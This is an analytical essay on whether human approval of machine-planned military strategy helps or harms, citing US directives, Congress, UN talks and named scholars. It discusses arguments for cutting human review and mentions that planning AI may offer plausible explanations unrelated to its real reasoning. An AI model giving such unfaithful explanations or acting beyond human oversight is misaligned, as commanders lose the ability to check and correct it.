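# Does human oversight make machine-planned military strategy worse?

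## The question, its terms and the current rules

Military planning means deciding which forces will do what, where and when to reach an objective set by a government or a higher commander. Staffs of officers have long done this with maps, tables and debate, and software can now do part of it. A machine planner is a program that generates or ranks military plans by searching through possibilities, by reinforcement learning (training through trial and error against a score) or with a language model. A person usually still has to approve the result, and people disagree about how that affects the plan. Some expect the software to find unusual plans that reach the same objective with fewer deaths, and expect officers to reject those plans because the officers cannot follow the reasoning. Others hold that the officer's judgment ties a plan to the purpose of the war and catches the software's mistakes.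 A third group would rather set limits in advance than have someone approve each decision.

Suppose an enemy brigade is about to cross a river by a bridge beside a town. The staff plan to bomb the bridge. The machine planner ranks another plan first, which is to disable the brigade's fuel supply and jam its radios so that it halts short of the river and cannot coordinate. The planner's simulation predicts 60 deaths among soldiers and townspeople if the bridge is bombed, and 25 if the brigade is stranded. It estimates a 90 per cent chance that bombing will stop the crossing, and an 80 per cent chance that stranding the brigade will. An officer has to approve one of the two plans within six hours. She knows what happens when aircraft bomb a bridge, but she has never seen a brigade stranded this way and has little to go on except the simulation. She may also know something that the simulation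 leaves out, for instance that the town's hospital runs its generators on fuel from the depot that supplies the brigade.

### How officers and software make a plan

A candidate plan of this kind is called a course of action. Armies differ in how they arrive at one, but the US Army's procedure is fairly typical. The staff analyses the mission and then drafts several courses of action. Each must be feasible with the forces and time available, acceptable in its expected losses and risk, suited to the objective, complete, and different enough from the others to be a real alternative. The staff then wargames them, with some officers playing the enemy, and works through move, reaction and counter-move, noting losses and weak points. Next it compares the courses of action against criteria such as speed, simplicity and risk to civilians, often in a table that gives each criterion a weight. The commander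 hears a recommendation and accepts it, changes it or sends the staff back to work. Orders go out after the commander has approved a course of action.

A machine planner covers similar ground in four steps. It generates candidates, possibly thousands of them. It simulates each one many times, varying the weather, the enemy's behaviour and plain luck. It scores the results with an objective function, the number that the planner tries to make as high as possible, and it ranks the candidates by their average score. A simple objective function for the river would give 100 points for stopping the crossing and take away w points for each death:

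score = 100 × (chance of stopping the crossing) − w × (expected deaths)

Bombing the bridge then scores 90 − 60w and stranding the brigade scores 80 − 25w. Stranding scores higher when w exceeds 10/35, or about 0.29 points per death. Below that value, the same software with the same simulation recommends bombing. Whoever chose w therefore settled much of the answer, probably months before the officer saw the list. A language model can also draft a course of action without simulating anything, and then there may be no explicit score to inspect.

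A machine planner also changes the officer's position, because her approval may be the only human judgment on the plan. In the staff procedure it is the last of many, and she has probably sat through some of the arguments that led to the plan.

Writers on the subject describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves. At the river, an officer would have to sign the stranding plan before any unit moves. A human is on the loop when the system acts unless a supervising person stops it, so the orders would go out at two o'clock unless the officer halts them. A human is out of the loop when nobody is placed to approve or stop the system's actions, and the top-ranked plan would go straight to the jammers and drones.

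The word "autonomous" does not correspond exactly to any of these. In 2012 the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", a definition the Federation of American Scientists reproduced when it appeared. This covers both a weapon that a supervisor could still stop and one that nobody is watching.

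In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. It did not publish the revision, but Bloomberg's reporters read it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. The drafters describe current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. They anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which describes a human on the loop, though they don't use that term. They add that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but warn commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

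### Approving a plan and approving a strike

Reviewing a plan is a different job from reviewing a strike. If the officer approves the stranding plan, it breaks down into perhaps forty separate strikes and jamming missions, and someone may have to approve each of those as well. The person who reviews a strike needs to know whether the vehicle is a fuel truck, whether it belongs to the brigade and who is standing next to it. These are questions of fact, and an investigator can often answer them afterwards. The person who reviews the plan has to judge whether a brigade without fuel will surrender, dig in or walk into the town. Only one of the two plans will be carried out, so nobody will learn for certain what would have happened under the other.

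Most of the evidence on human review concerns strikes, or single judgments that resemble them. It applies to plans only with some care, because checking a target is a different job from judging a campaign. In the 2026 war in Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that US forces hit a girls' school by mistake because reportedly outdated data listed it as a military facility. Neither report establishes that software picked the target. A reviewer with a current map could have caught an error like the one NOTUS describes without holding any opinion on the campaign, and could have checked every target perfectly while still approving a badly conceived campaign.

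### Worse than what?

Whether oversight makes a plan worse depends on whether one compares the human and machine together with the human alone, the machine alone, or the better of the two. An army deciding whether to buy a machine planner cares about the comparison with its officers working alone. An army that already has the planner and is deciding whether to keep the human reviewer cares about the comparison with the machine alone. To beat the better of the two, the human and machine together must outperform both.

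The comparisons can give different answers, as an example with invented numbers for the river crossing shows. In eighty of a hundred crossings, the machine's top plan is good and leads to 25 deaths. In the other twenty, it rests on a mistake, such as the one about the hospital's fuel, and leads to 100 deaths. The staff's plan always leads to 60 deaths, and the officer uses it whenever she rejects the machine's. She rejects half of the bad machine plans (her catch rate) and some share of the good ones (her false rejection rate).

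| Who decides | Deaths over 100 crossings |
|---|---|
| Staff alone | 6,000 |
| Machine alone | 4,000 |
| Machine plus a reviewer who rejects 20% of good plans | 4,160 |
| Machine plus a reviewer who rejects 10% of good plans | 3,880 |

When the officer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the machine's good plans, the two together save 1,840 more lives than the staff alone but 160 fewer than the machine alone. An army that compared the pair only with the staff would miss that loss. If she halved her false rejections, the pair would save more lives than either the staff or the machine alone. She breaks even with the machine alone when she rejects about one good plan in seven.

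More generally, let b be the share of machine plans that are bad, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. Let G be the lives saved by catching a bad plan, L the lives lost by rejecting a good one, and D the average number of lives lost because review takes time. Review improves on the machine alone when

b × c × G > (1 − b) × f × L + D

The table sets D at zero, which favours the reviewer. She could reduce D by checking less, but c would probably fall too, particularly if she is prone to automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output without enough checking. The values of b, c, f and the other terms mostly have to be measured rather than settled by principle. Such measurements are scarce for whole military plans, although the US Air Force has begun trials of planning software against human planners.

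The table also counts only deaths. A commander would count failed missions too, and the stranding plan fails more often than the bombing. An arrangement can do better on deaths and worse on failed missions, or the reverse.

### What the rules require

The most cited US rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It says autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is a looser standard than requiring a human in the loop, yet a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had kept the phrase from 2012 and missed a chance to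 clarify it. The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023). It does require two levels of review before a weapons programme can leave the research stage.

The directive probably matters less for machine planners than its fame suggests. It exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that ranks courses of action does not fire anything. On a plain reading, the directive covers the drones that hit the fuel trucks but not the software that proposed hitting them. Its stated aim supports this reading. The U.S. Department of Defense describes that aim as reducing failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which roughly means attacks that nobody meant to make. A plan that works exactly as ordered but kills more people than an alternative would have is not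 a failure in that sense.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software kill chain (the linked programs that lead from finding a target to striking it) should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

The wording may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum suggests the direction of the update. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor how a system runs and what results, and "take corrective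 action as needed". An officer on the loop would satisfy this. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable throughout but does not require them to approve each decision beforehand.

Congress has come closer to regulating planning itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes how the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to NOTUS, the draft would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without such judgment. That rule would cover the officer at the river, but the draft doesn't specify what her judgment must involve, so reading the summary and clicking "approve" might be enough.

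Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been pushing the software into use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force. One of its projects, Agent Network, is to build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes. In June the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of such agents for commanders and promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. He made no such promise about choosing between plans. In a January speech, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers intend.

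There is some evidence on how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes the findings. The auditors surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300. Some of the ten projects identify targets automatically, and others are meant to improve tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the six "responsible AI" tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

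The sample was only ten projects, some at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The answers about monitoring are still a problem for proposals to put humans on the loop, because supervisors have to monitor a system to know when to stop it. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to spell out its oversight office's responsibilities and deal with the understaffing, but had acted on neither by 22 October.

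Other governments word the standard differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO, and "meaningful human control" in a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. Campaigners tend to ask for "meaningful human control", which they regard as stronger than the American phrase. None of these wordings specifies how long a reviewer must have, what she must understand or how often she must be right.

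China and the United States have a looser understanding between them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters dispatch of 20 November 2026, reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers whole operations, so it comes closer to the approval of plans than most of the other rules do. But "involved" is a weak requirement, and the dispatch gives only the American account. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. It is also unclear which operations count as major. An earlier understanding was narrower and somewhat firmer.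 In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary echoed the White House's statement, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

The widest negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026, ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt such rules quickly. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) explains that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and that the convention works by unanimity. The states did agree to have a group of governmental experts draft an instrument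 over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

The instrument's contents are also undecided. The draft text required a person to verify any AI-selected target before a strike, but US and Russian delegates had that requirement removed in September, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. The experts could restore it. It would then apply to the strikes on the fuel trucks, but each army would still decide for itself who chooses between stranding the brigade and bombing the bridge.

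## The argument that human approval makes machine plans worse

Several people who teach or advise American officers expect the officer at the river to make the choice worse. They have three reasons, which are easy to confuse because some of these people hold all three. She may reject the machine's best plans because she can't follow them. She may face so many decisions that her approval becomes a formality that still takes time. Or a machine built to count lives may spare more people than a frightened or tired commander would. These reasons depend on different facts, so it is possible to accept any one and reject the others.

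### Plans the reviewer cannot follow

Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* describes a conference on artificial intelligence and command, held by the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, probably in 2018 or 2019. Participants asked what a commander should do with a strategy too complex for a person to understand. One expert said that software can print a proof that its plan is the best available, assuming the information it received is correct, but that nobody could check the proof. To show that no better plan exists, the proof has to go through a branching tree of possible moves that is far too big for a person to read.

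According to this argument, people want a machine planner because it can think of things they can't. An officer who approves only what she understands gives up much of that advantage, since the plans she understands are roughly the ones her staff could have written. An opponent who trusts his machine can use strange but effective plans that she would reject. One participant asked when a commander should give up trying to understand and just "hit the I-believe button".

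Breaking Defense's reporter offered Amazon's warehouses as a civilian parallel. Workers there put incoming goods on whatever shelf has room, ketchup beside laptops, because software remembers where everything is and works out the route for each order. A manager who insisted on a layout he could keep in his head would have a slower and more expensive warehouse. (Amazon can check the results against its costs every day, which an army choosing between two campaigns cannot.)

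The fullest version of the argument comes from Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*. Andrew Hill is a professor at the War College who helped organise the conference, and Dustin Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command. They expect advanced planning software to outdo people at strategy in some complex fields, because it can find faint patterns in millions of past wargames and practise against itself without copying human habits. They also claim that commanders will find a machine's judgment harder to understand the more creative it is. Asking the machine to explain itself won't help much, they argue, because it may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with its actual calculation, and a commander in a hurry can't tell whether the explanation is true.

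Their historical example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. General Grant proposed to march his army deep into enemy territory, cut it off from its own supplies and attack the city from the rear. General Sherman, an excellent soldier, thought an enemy would gladly spend a year manoeuvring Grant into such a position. But he was Grant's subordinate and had no veto. He followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. In this example, Sherman represents an experienced human reviewer who misjudges a plan. If Grant had needed his approval, the army might never have marched.

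Sherman also knew Grant and had reasons to trust him. Hill and Blair want to give commanders a comparable basis for trusting software, rather than have them simply obey it. They propose that several independently built AI systems work on the same problem, and that a plan reach the commander only if their answers agree closely enough. They borrow this from the artillery, where a crew fires only when separate calculations of the firing data match. The commander would rely on the agreement between the systems without needing to follow their reasoning. If the systems disagreed, a person would investigate. One difficulty is that a plan original enough for only one of the systems to find would fail the test and go to a person who can't follow it.

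*Meat Versus Machines* questions the view, which many people would share, that an officer's feeling that a plan is wrong is worth something even when the officer can't follow the plan. It is the first of three essays that Hill and Stephen Gerras, a retired colonel who teaches behavioural science at the War College, published in September 2024, and it appeared in the college's online journal, War Room. Hill and Gerras separate three things that people call intuition. They set aside spiritual insight because no test could count against it, and they regard evolved gut feelings as useful shortcuts full of bias. They take the trained intuition of experts more seriously. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters match a new fire to one they remember and usually act well on the match. But when Paul Meehl compared the predictions of clinical psychologists and other professionals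 with those of simple statistical formulas, the formulas did at least as well.

Hill and Gerras reconcile the two findings with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's rule that an expert's intuition deserves trust only where the environment is predictable, the expert has practised many times, and feedback is quick and clear. War seldom offers these conditions, and commanders who judge badly may not survive to learn from their mistakes. Hill and Gerras say the superiority of human judgment is a theory that armies should test before they build their systems around it, but they don't conclude that human judgment is worse.

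The value of an officer's review depends on which good plans she rejects, as well as how many. In the invented figures for the hundred river crossings, the reviewer who wrongly rejected 10 per cent of good plans saved 120 more lives than the machine alone, but only on the assumption that she rejected good plans at random. Suppose instead that sixty of the eighty good plans look familiar and save 30 lives each compared with the staff's plan, while twenty look bizarre and save 50 each. The average good plan still saves 35 lives. If she still rejects 10 per cent of the good plans, but all eight are bizarre-looking ones, her mistakes lose 400 lives instead of 280. Catching half of the bad plans also saves 400, so her review no longer saves any lives overall.

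The argument therefore needs three factual premises. Machine planners must find effective plans that people would miss. Reviewers must reject those plans more often than ordinary ones. Strangeness must not be a good sign that a plan is flawed, because if it were, reviewers who rejected strange plans would be catching errors as well as losing opportunities. The stranding plan, for instance, might look odd to the officer because nobody has thought of it before or because it ignores the hospital.

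Some conference participants thought accepting such plans would change what command means. Officers learn to keep plans simple so that the plans survive confusion, but robots can carry out complicated orders without forgetting them. Officers also learn to put one person in charge, but Breaking Defense asks whether an officer is really in command if she has the final say over plans she can't understand. She might only set the planner's criteria, such as how many American soldiers' deaths to accept to save 100 civilians, and then follow the plan it produces. In the river example, that would mean choosing w and not changing the plan.

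### More decisions than a person can make

An officer might understand each plan perfectly well and still make things worse because she has too many to judge. Hill and Gerras develop this argument in their second essay, which came out on 12 September 2024. Their target is the idea of "humans with AI", which they take to be US policy. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School put the civilian version in a slogan, that AI won't replace humans but humans with AI will replace humans without it. Hill and Gerras (2024) break the idea into four steps:

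1. People have valuable decision-making abilities that machines cannot and will not replicate.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that people cannot and will not replicate.
3. People and machines together have a larger set of abilities than either has alone.
4. Therefore people and machines working together will outperform either working alone.

Their first essay disputes step 1. Here they grant it for the sake of argument and say that step 4 can still be false, because the pair may have an ability but no chance to use it. The officer knows about the hospital's generators and the planner has the figure for how much fuel the brigade burns, so the pair has both pieces of information. But if forty requests arrive in ten minutes, she may never think of the hospital. Step 4 also requires the pair to beat the better of the two, not just the staff.

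Hill and Gerras predict that performance will deteriorate in three stages. First, the demand for decisions rises, because sensors, drones and networks produce more information and shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. Next, people lose control of the pace of decisions. Finally, decisions pile up, and tired, overloaded officers decide badly, late or not at all. A late decision can do more damage than a bad one when hundreds of drones depend on it, because each later step uses older information.

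In the last stage, people look for ways out. Everyone else is too busy to help and military culture discourages giving up, so they improvise. Hill and Gerras compare them to Lucille Ball in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who falls behind while wrapping sweets on a conveyor belt and starts stuffing them into her hat. The supervisor sees no unwrapped sweets and orders a faster belt. An overwhelmed headquarters could likewise appear to be coping, and its commanders might send it more work.

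In one of the three improvisations the essay describes in detail, an officer may bundle decisions, approving the whole attack on the brigade's fuel supply at once instead of each of the forty strikes and jamming missions within it. She still counts as a human in the loop, but for the individual strikes she is at best on the loop. In another, she may defer to the machine too readily and approve its recommendations without the required checks, as one Israeli officer said he did with a targeting system called Lavender.

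She may also change the system's settings without permission to shorten her queue. Hill and Gerras list four changes that would tempt her: marking urgent decisions as routine, giving herself longer to respond, asking for summaries instead of full information, and letting the software handle more decisions on its own. But longer response times could upset the timing of other units, and a summary might leave out the hospital. Lowering the threshold for automatic action might let the software make decisions that its designers never meant it to make.

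Hill and Gerras worry about how such shortcuts combine. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called accidents "normal" in complex, tightly linked systems because small errors interact and spread. An officer who quietly changes a setting solves her own problem but may create one for a unit she doesn't know about. The shortcuts can become routine because they seem to work.

In this argument, the officer approves nearly every plan, so her catch rate falls towards zero while the delay remains. This is almost the opposite of the comprehension argument, in which she rejects too many good plans and so has a high false rejection rate. Both behaviours could occur in one army, for instance if officers scrutinised campaign plans slowly and approved strikes hastily, but they can't both occur in the same decision.

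The argument holds only if decisions arrive faster than people can judge them, commanders can't slow the flow or add enough reviewers, and the reviewers' shortcuts do more harm than leaving the machine alone would. The premise about speed fits the approval of strikes much better than the approval of plans. The officer at the river has six hours to consider two courses of action. She would face that kind of pace only if the planner revised its plan every few minutes as the brigade reacted, and she had to approve each revision.

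A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, limits the speed argument to "a specific class of decisions, in a specific class of operational environments", where its author thinks a human step can guarantee defeat. The author lists planning among the work where people "add real value". So someone can firmly believe the speed argument and still want an officer to choose between the bridge and the fuel.

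The author starts with cyber defence, where a wrong automatic decision usually does less harm than a wrong strike. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection for later in 2026 was less than an hour. If software can write a repair at once but someone must review it before it is applied, an attacker may exploit the flaw first.

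The author stops short of recommending full autonomy for lethal strikes, but questions what a human reviewer adds. Repeating the machine's analysis removes much of the reason for using a machine, while not repeating it removes much of the reason for having a reviewer. The author allows that she could do a quick check and catch obvious mistakes that software makes and people wouldn't. But she can't verify the reasoning at the speed of the operation, and under pressure she may just sign off, in which case her review delays the strike without reducing the risk it was meant to reduce.

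The author would slow the system or narrow its task until real review is possible, or else admit that the system is autonomous and design its controls accordingly. The choice would depend on whether a mistake can be reversed and how far its effects can spread. Hill and Gerras go further. They think that AI systems that can make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable, and that in high-intensity war the humans-with-AI approach will fail almost everywhere it matters.

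### A machine that counts lives

Hill and Gerras also suggest that removing the human from the decision could save lives. They write that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk "may produce more compassionate choices" than a person using an AI designed only for decision support.

The comparison is between two different machines as well as between a machine and a person. Suppose the planner at the river has authority to act and its designers have set w at 0.5 points per death. Stranding the brigade scores 67.5 and bombing the bridge scores 60, so the planner strands the brigade. Now suppose an officer instead receives both options as advice, knowing that bombing is more likely to stop the crossing and that her superiors will blame her if the brigade gets across. If she chooses to bomb the bridge, the expected death toll rises from 25 to 60. But the army could have given her a planner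 with the same value of w and told her to follow its priorities. The argument holds only if she would still depart from those priorities, mostly in ways that raise the expected death toll.

Hill and Gerras offer one reason why she might. Shane Schweitzer and other researchers asked people to judge job applicants. Participants rated the applicants as less human, for instance less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, when they believed that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If something similar happens in war, a machine's advice could make the officer colder than either she or the machine would be alone. Choosing among job applicants is very different from choosing whom to bomb, and Hill and Gerras claim only that such systems "may have strange effects".

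In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicts more broadly that AI will dramatically reduce death rates in war, because leaders now make terrible decisions under great pressure and with little information. He proposes giving commanders and politicians AI advisers. This supports using machine planners but not removing human review, since an adviser leaves the decision to the person advised. However, if wartime leaders decide as badly as he says, they might also reject good advice.

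Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave a more detailed account in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A soldier who fears for his life may shoot first at someone he can't identify. A robot doesn't need to protect itself in the same way, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has better evidence about the target. It also feels no anger after a friend's death, and it won't bend new evidence to fit earlier expectations. Arkin claims only that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, not that they would behave perfectly. He has proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would block attacks violating those laws or the soldiers' orders about when they may fire.

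Arkin writes about weapons, and not all of his reasons apply to planners. The officer in the river example is probably in a headquarters some distance away, and nobody is shooting at her. She may still be exhausted, angry or attached to her first idea, so those parts of his case could apply. His point about self-preservation mostly doesn't, unless it includes protecting her career.

The argument counts against human approval of plans only if fear, fatigue or anger causes avoidable deaths when commanders choose between plans, and not only when soldiers fire. Governments must also set w high and keep it there when they are losing. Finally, the planner must predict deaths accurately, because if its predictions are wrong, a high w will lead it to protect the wrong people.

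### An opponent who does not wait

This argument becomes more urgent if the enemy drops human approval. Frank Kendall, as Secretary of the Air Force, said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He accepted that people could supervise and watch the AI, but thought that trying to intervene would also mean losing. Hill and Gerras (2024) quote him in their third essay, published on 19 September, and give three reasons why Russia and China may go further than the United States in letting AI systems take lethal decisions.

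Russia and China have falling birth rates and shrinking working-age populations, so machines could make up for a future shortage of soldiers. Authoritarian governments also have to fear their own armies. A centrally controlled drone fleet can't join a coup the way a regiment can, and a government that relies on one needs fewer regiments. Third, both countries fear falling behind the United States, and Hill and Gerras expect this fear to outweigh whatever moral doubts their leaders share with Western ones. Hill and Gerras were writing two years before the understanding with China that Bessent described.

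The Cipher Brief article is more tentative at first, saying that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling" on speed, but it ends by warning that they aren't waiting. The argument works only if an opponent removes human approval and his forces become more effective as a result. He might only make mistakes faster. If he does gain, a delay that would have been harmless against a slower enemy becomes harmful. For example, the officer may have six hours to choose only because the brigade's commander also needs six hours.

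Hill and Gerras don't think moral objections will stop the development of such systems. They say such objections have a dismal record against new weapons, and that governments do better at regulating weapons after both sides have them. They want the United States to pursue arms control while it develops these systems, because they doubt it can lead negotiations over systems it doesn't have.

They also want the systems tested against human experts in complex, highly uncertain simulated battles, with "better than the best" as the standard. They would accept a negative result only after repeated failures in good-faith research, which they expect to take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions.

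## The argument that human judgment makes machine plans better

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into parts and ask which of them a machine can do. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning has made predictions easier to produce, and that this raises the value of good data and clear judgment, which a prediction needs to be useful. Armies at war are often short of both, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an army that relies more on AI to depend more on its people.

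They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from the information at hand. This includes forecasting, recognising a tank in a photograph and translating a sentence. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In an example from Lindsay's later work, a weather forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it. In the river case, the planner's figures for deaths and for the chance of stopping the crossing are predictions. The weight w is a judgment, and you couldn't find the right value for it by improving the simulation.

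The economic part of the argument is about complements, goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Likewise, a staff that used to compare three courses of action may now receive hundreds, and someone has to decide what their different results are worth.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, had already described when a machine can take over a whole decision. It needs plenty of reliable data, and people must be able to state in advance what should happen in each case. One act of human judgment can then cover thousands of decisions. Some medical diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, so the makers of diagnostic software could build the treatment in. With diabetes or depression the right treatment varies from patient to patient, and a doctor has to look at the prediction and decide. Combining the two conditions gives four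 cases:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines do better (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Strategy falls in the last box. Wars are rare and differ from one another, so a machine has few past cases to learn from, and enemies hide what they can. The people running a war also disagree about what they want from it. But Goldfarb and Lindsay put planning in a different box, where data is plentiful but hard to interpret, and people have to guide the software and check its work. Their case for human judgment is therefore stronger for deciding whether to fight over the river than for choosing between the bridge and the fuel.

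A machine planner might also learn judgment by studying a commander's past choices and inferring her value of w from them. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, it would be predicting her judgment, and it would do this best where she had made many similar choices. It would do badly on the choices Goldfarb and Lindsay care most about, which few commanders make twice. Even a good guess about her wishes would not give the planner the authority to act on them.

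### What automation needs around it

Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI has done so well in business because companies can rely heavily on institutions, the shared rules and standards that make other people's behaviour predictable. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and bills because it has standard maps, records of many earlier trips, and laws that most people obey. War breaks out where such arrangements are weak. Armies can still automate work that resembles a peacetime bureaucracy, such as supply and personnel, but Lindsay is much more doubtful about automating command.

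He tests war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up for tasks that suit machine learning. War seems to meet only one easily, tolerance for error, and even that disappears in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Every war has its peculiarities, so the software has few comparable cases to learn from. Goals in war are vague and disputed, so it doesn't get clear feedback on whether it has met them. Machine learning suits decisions that need no detailed explanation, but commanders expect their staffs to justify their advice. It also suits tasks that don't change quickly, so if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will make war less suitable for machine learning.

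One condition on Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's 2017 list now looks dated. It called for tasks that don't need long chains of reasoning based on background knowledge, but language models now handle many tasks that do. The conditions about feedback and comparable cases have held up better. A language model may have been trained on a thousand campaign histories, but nobody can carry out both plans for the river crossing to provide feedback on which was right.

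Lindsay's historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's project for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. Programmers couldn't test it under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. They had to make assumptions about enemy missiles, and the enemy could change the missiles on the day. Other military software became reliable because people repaired it in use. In Vietnam, for example, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. Parnas expected a missile war to last 30 to 90 minutes, which left no time for repairs. At the river there are six hours, so an officer who noticed a mistake could have the planner corrected and run again. She might improve the plan this way without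 rejecting anything.

### Aims that change

Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner, describes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* how his headquarters, US Forces Japan, worked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and tried other models for real campaign planning. The headquarters deals with military readiness, relations with an ally, policy and diplomacy, which have no common measure of success. The models kept producing tidy accounts of the command's purpose, but each account failed at some point, usually because it put one role above another. Denzel says better data or prompts would not have helped, because nobody can find a priority in the data and someone with authority has to choose it.

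The planners recommended that the commander accept three separate roles that didn't fit into one scheme. The software helped them reach that conclusion because drafting a new scheme took so little work that they could try many and see where each failed. Denzel wants staffs to show commanders several AI-generated versions along with their weak points. He fears they will instead present one balanced, well-written plan that hides the choices nobody has made. He says he has seen staffs treat such recommendations as a substitute for a decision.

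This is one participant's account of peacetime planning, with no comparison group. But if Denzel is right, approval adds little by itself, because an officer who signs a tidy plan without asking what it sacrifices hasn't exercised the judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay value.

Priorities can also change after the fighting starts. Erica Harper, of the Geneva Academy, which studies the law of war, wrote in 2024 that most conflicts end in negotiation, and gave the Indonesian province of Aceh as an example. In May 2004, after a year of martial law, Indonesia's army had a strong advantage over separatist rebels in a conflict that lasted thirty years. On 26 December a tsunami devastated the province. The government could have used the disaster to finish the war, but instead it let in 195 aid agencies and 16 foreign militaries, and assigned half of its 40,000 troops in Aceh to relief work. The rebels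 declared an immediate ceasefire, and within ten months the two sides had signed a peace agreement that gave Aceh special autonomy.

Planning software that still scored plans by the aims of 25 December might have recommended an offensive. Harper finds it hard to imagine software doing better than the people did. But Indonesia's government changed the aim, and it could have given the software the new aim the same day. An officer reviewing plans matters more when news reaches her before anyone has updated the software. Suppose that, an hour before her deadline at the river, her government opens talks with the brigade's commander about a surrender. Either kind of attack might end the talks, and neither score reflects that risk. If someone has told her about the talks, she can hold off.

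### An enemy who changes the data

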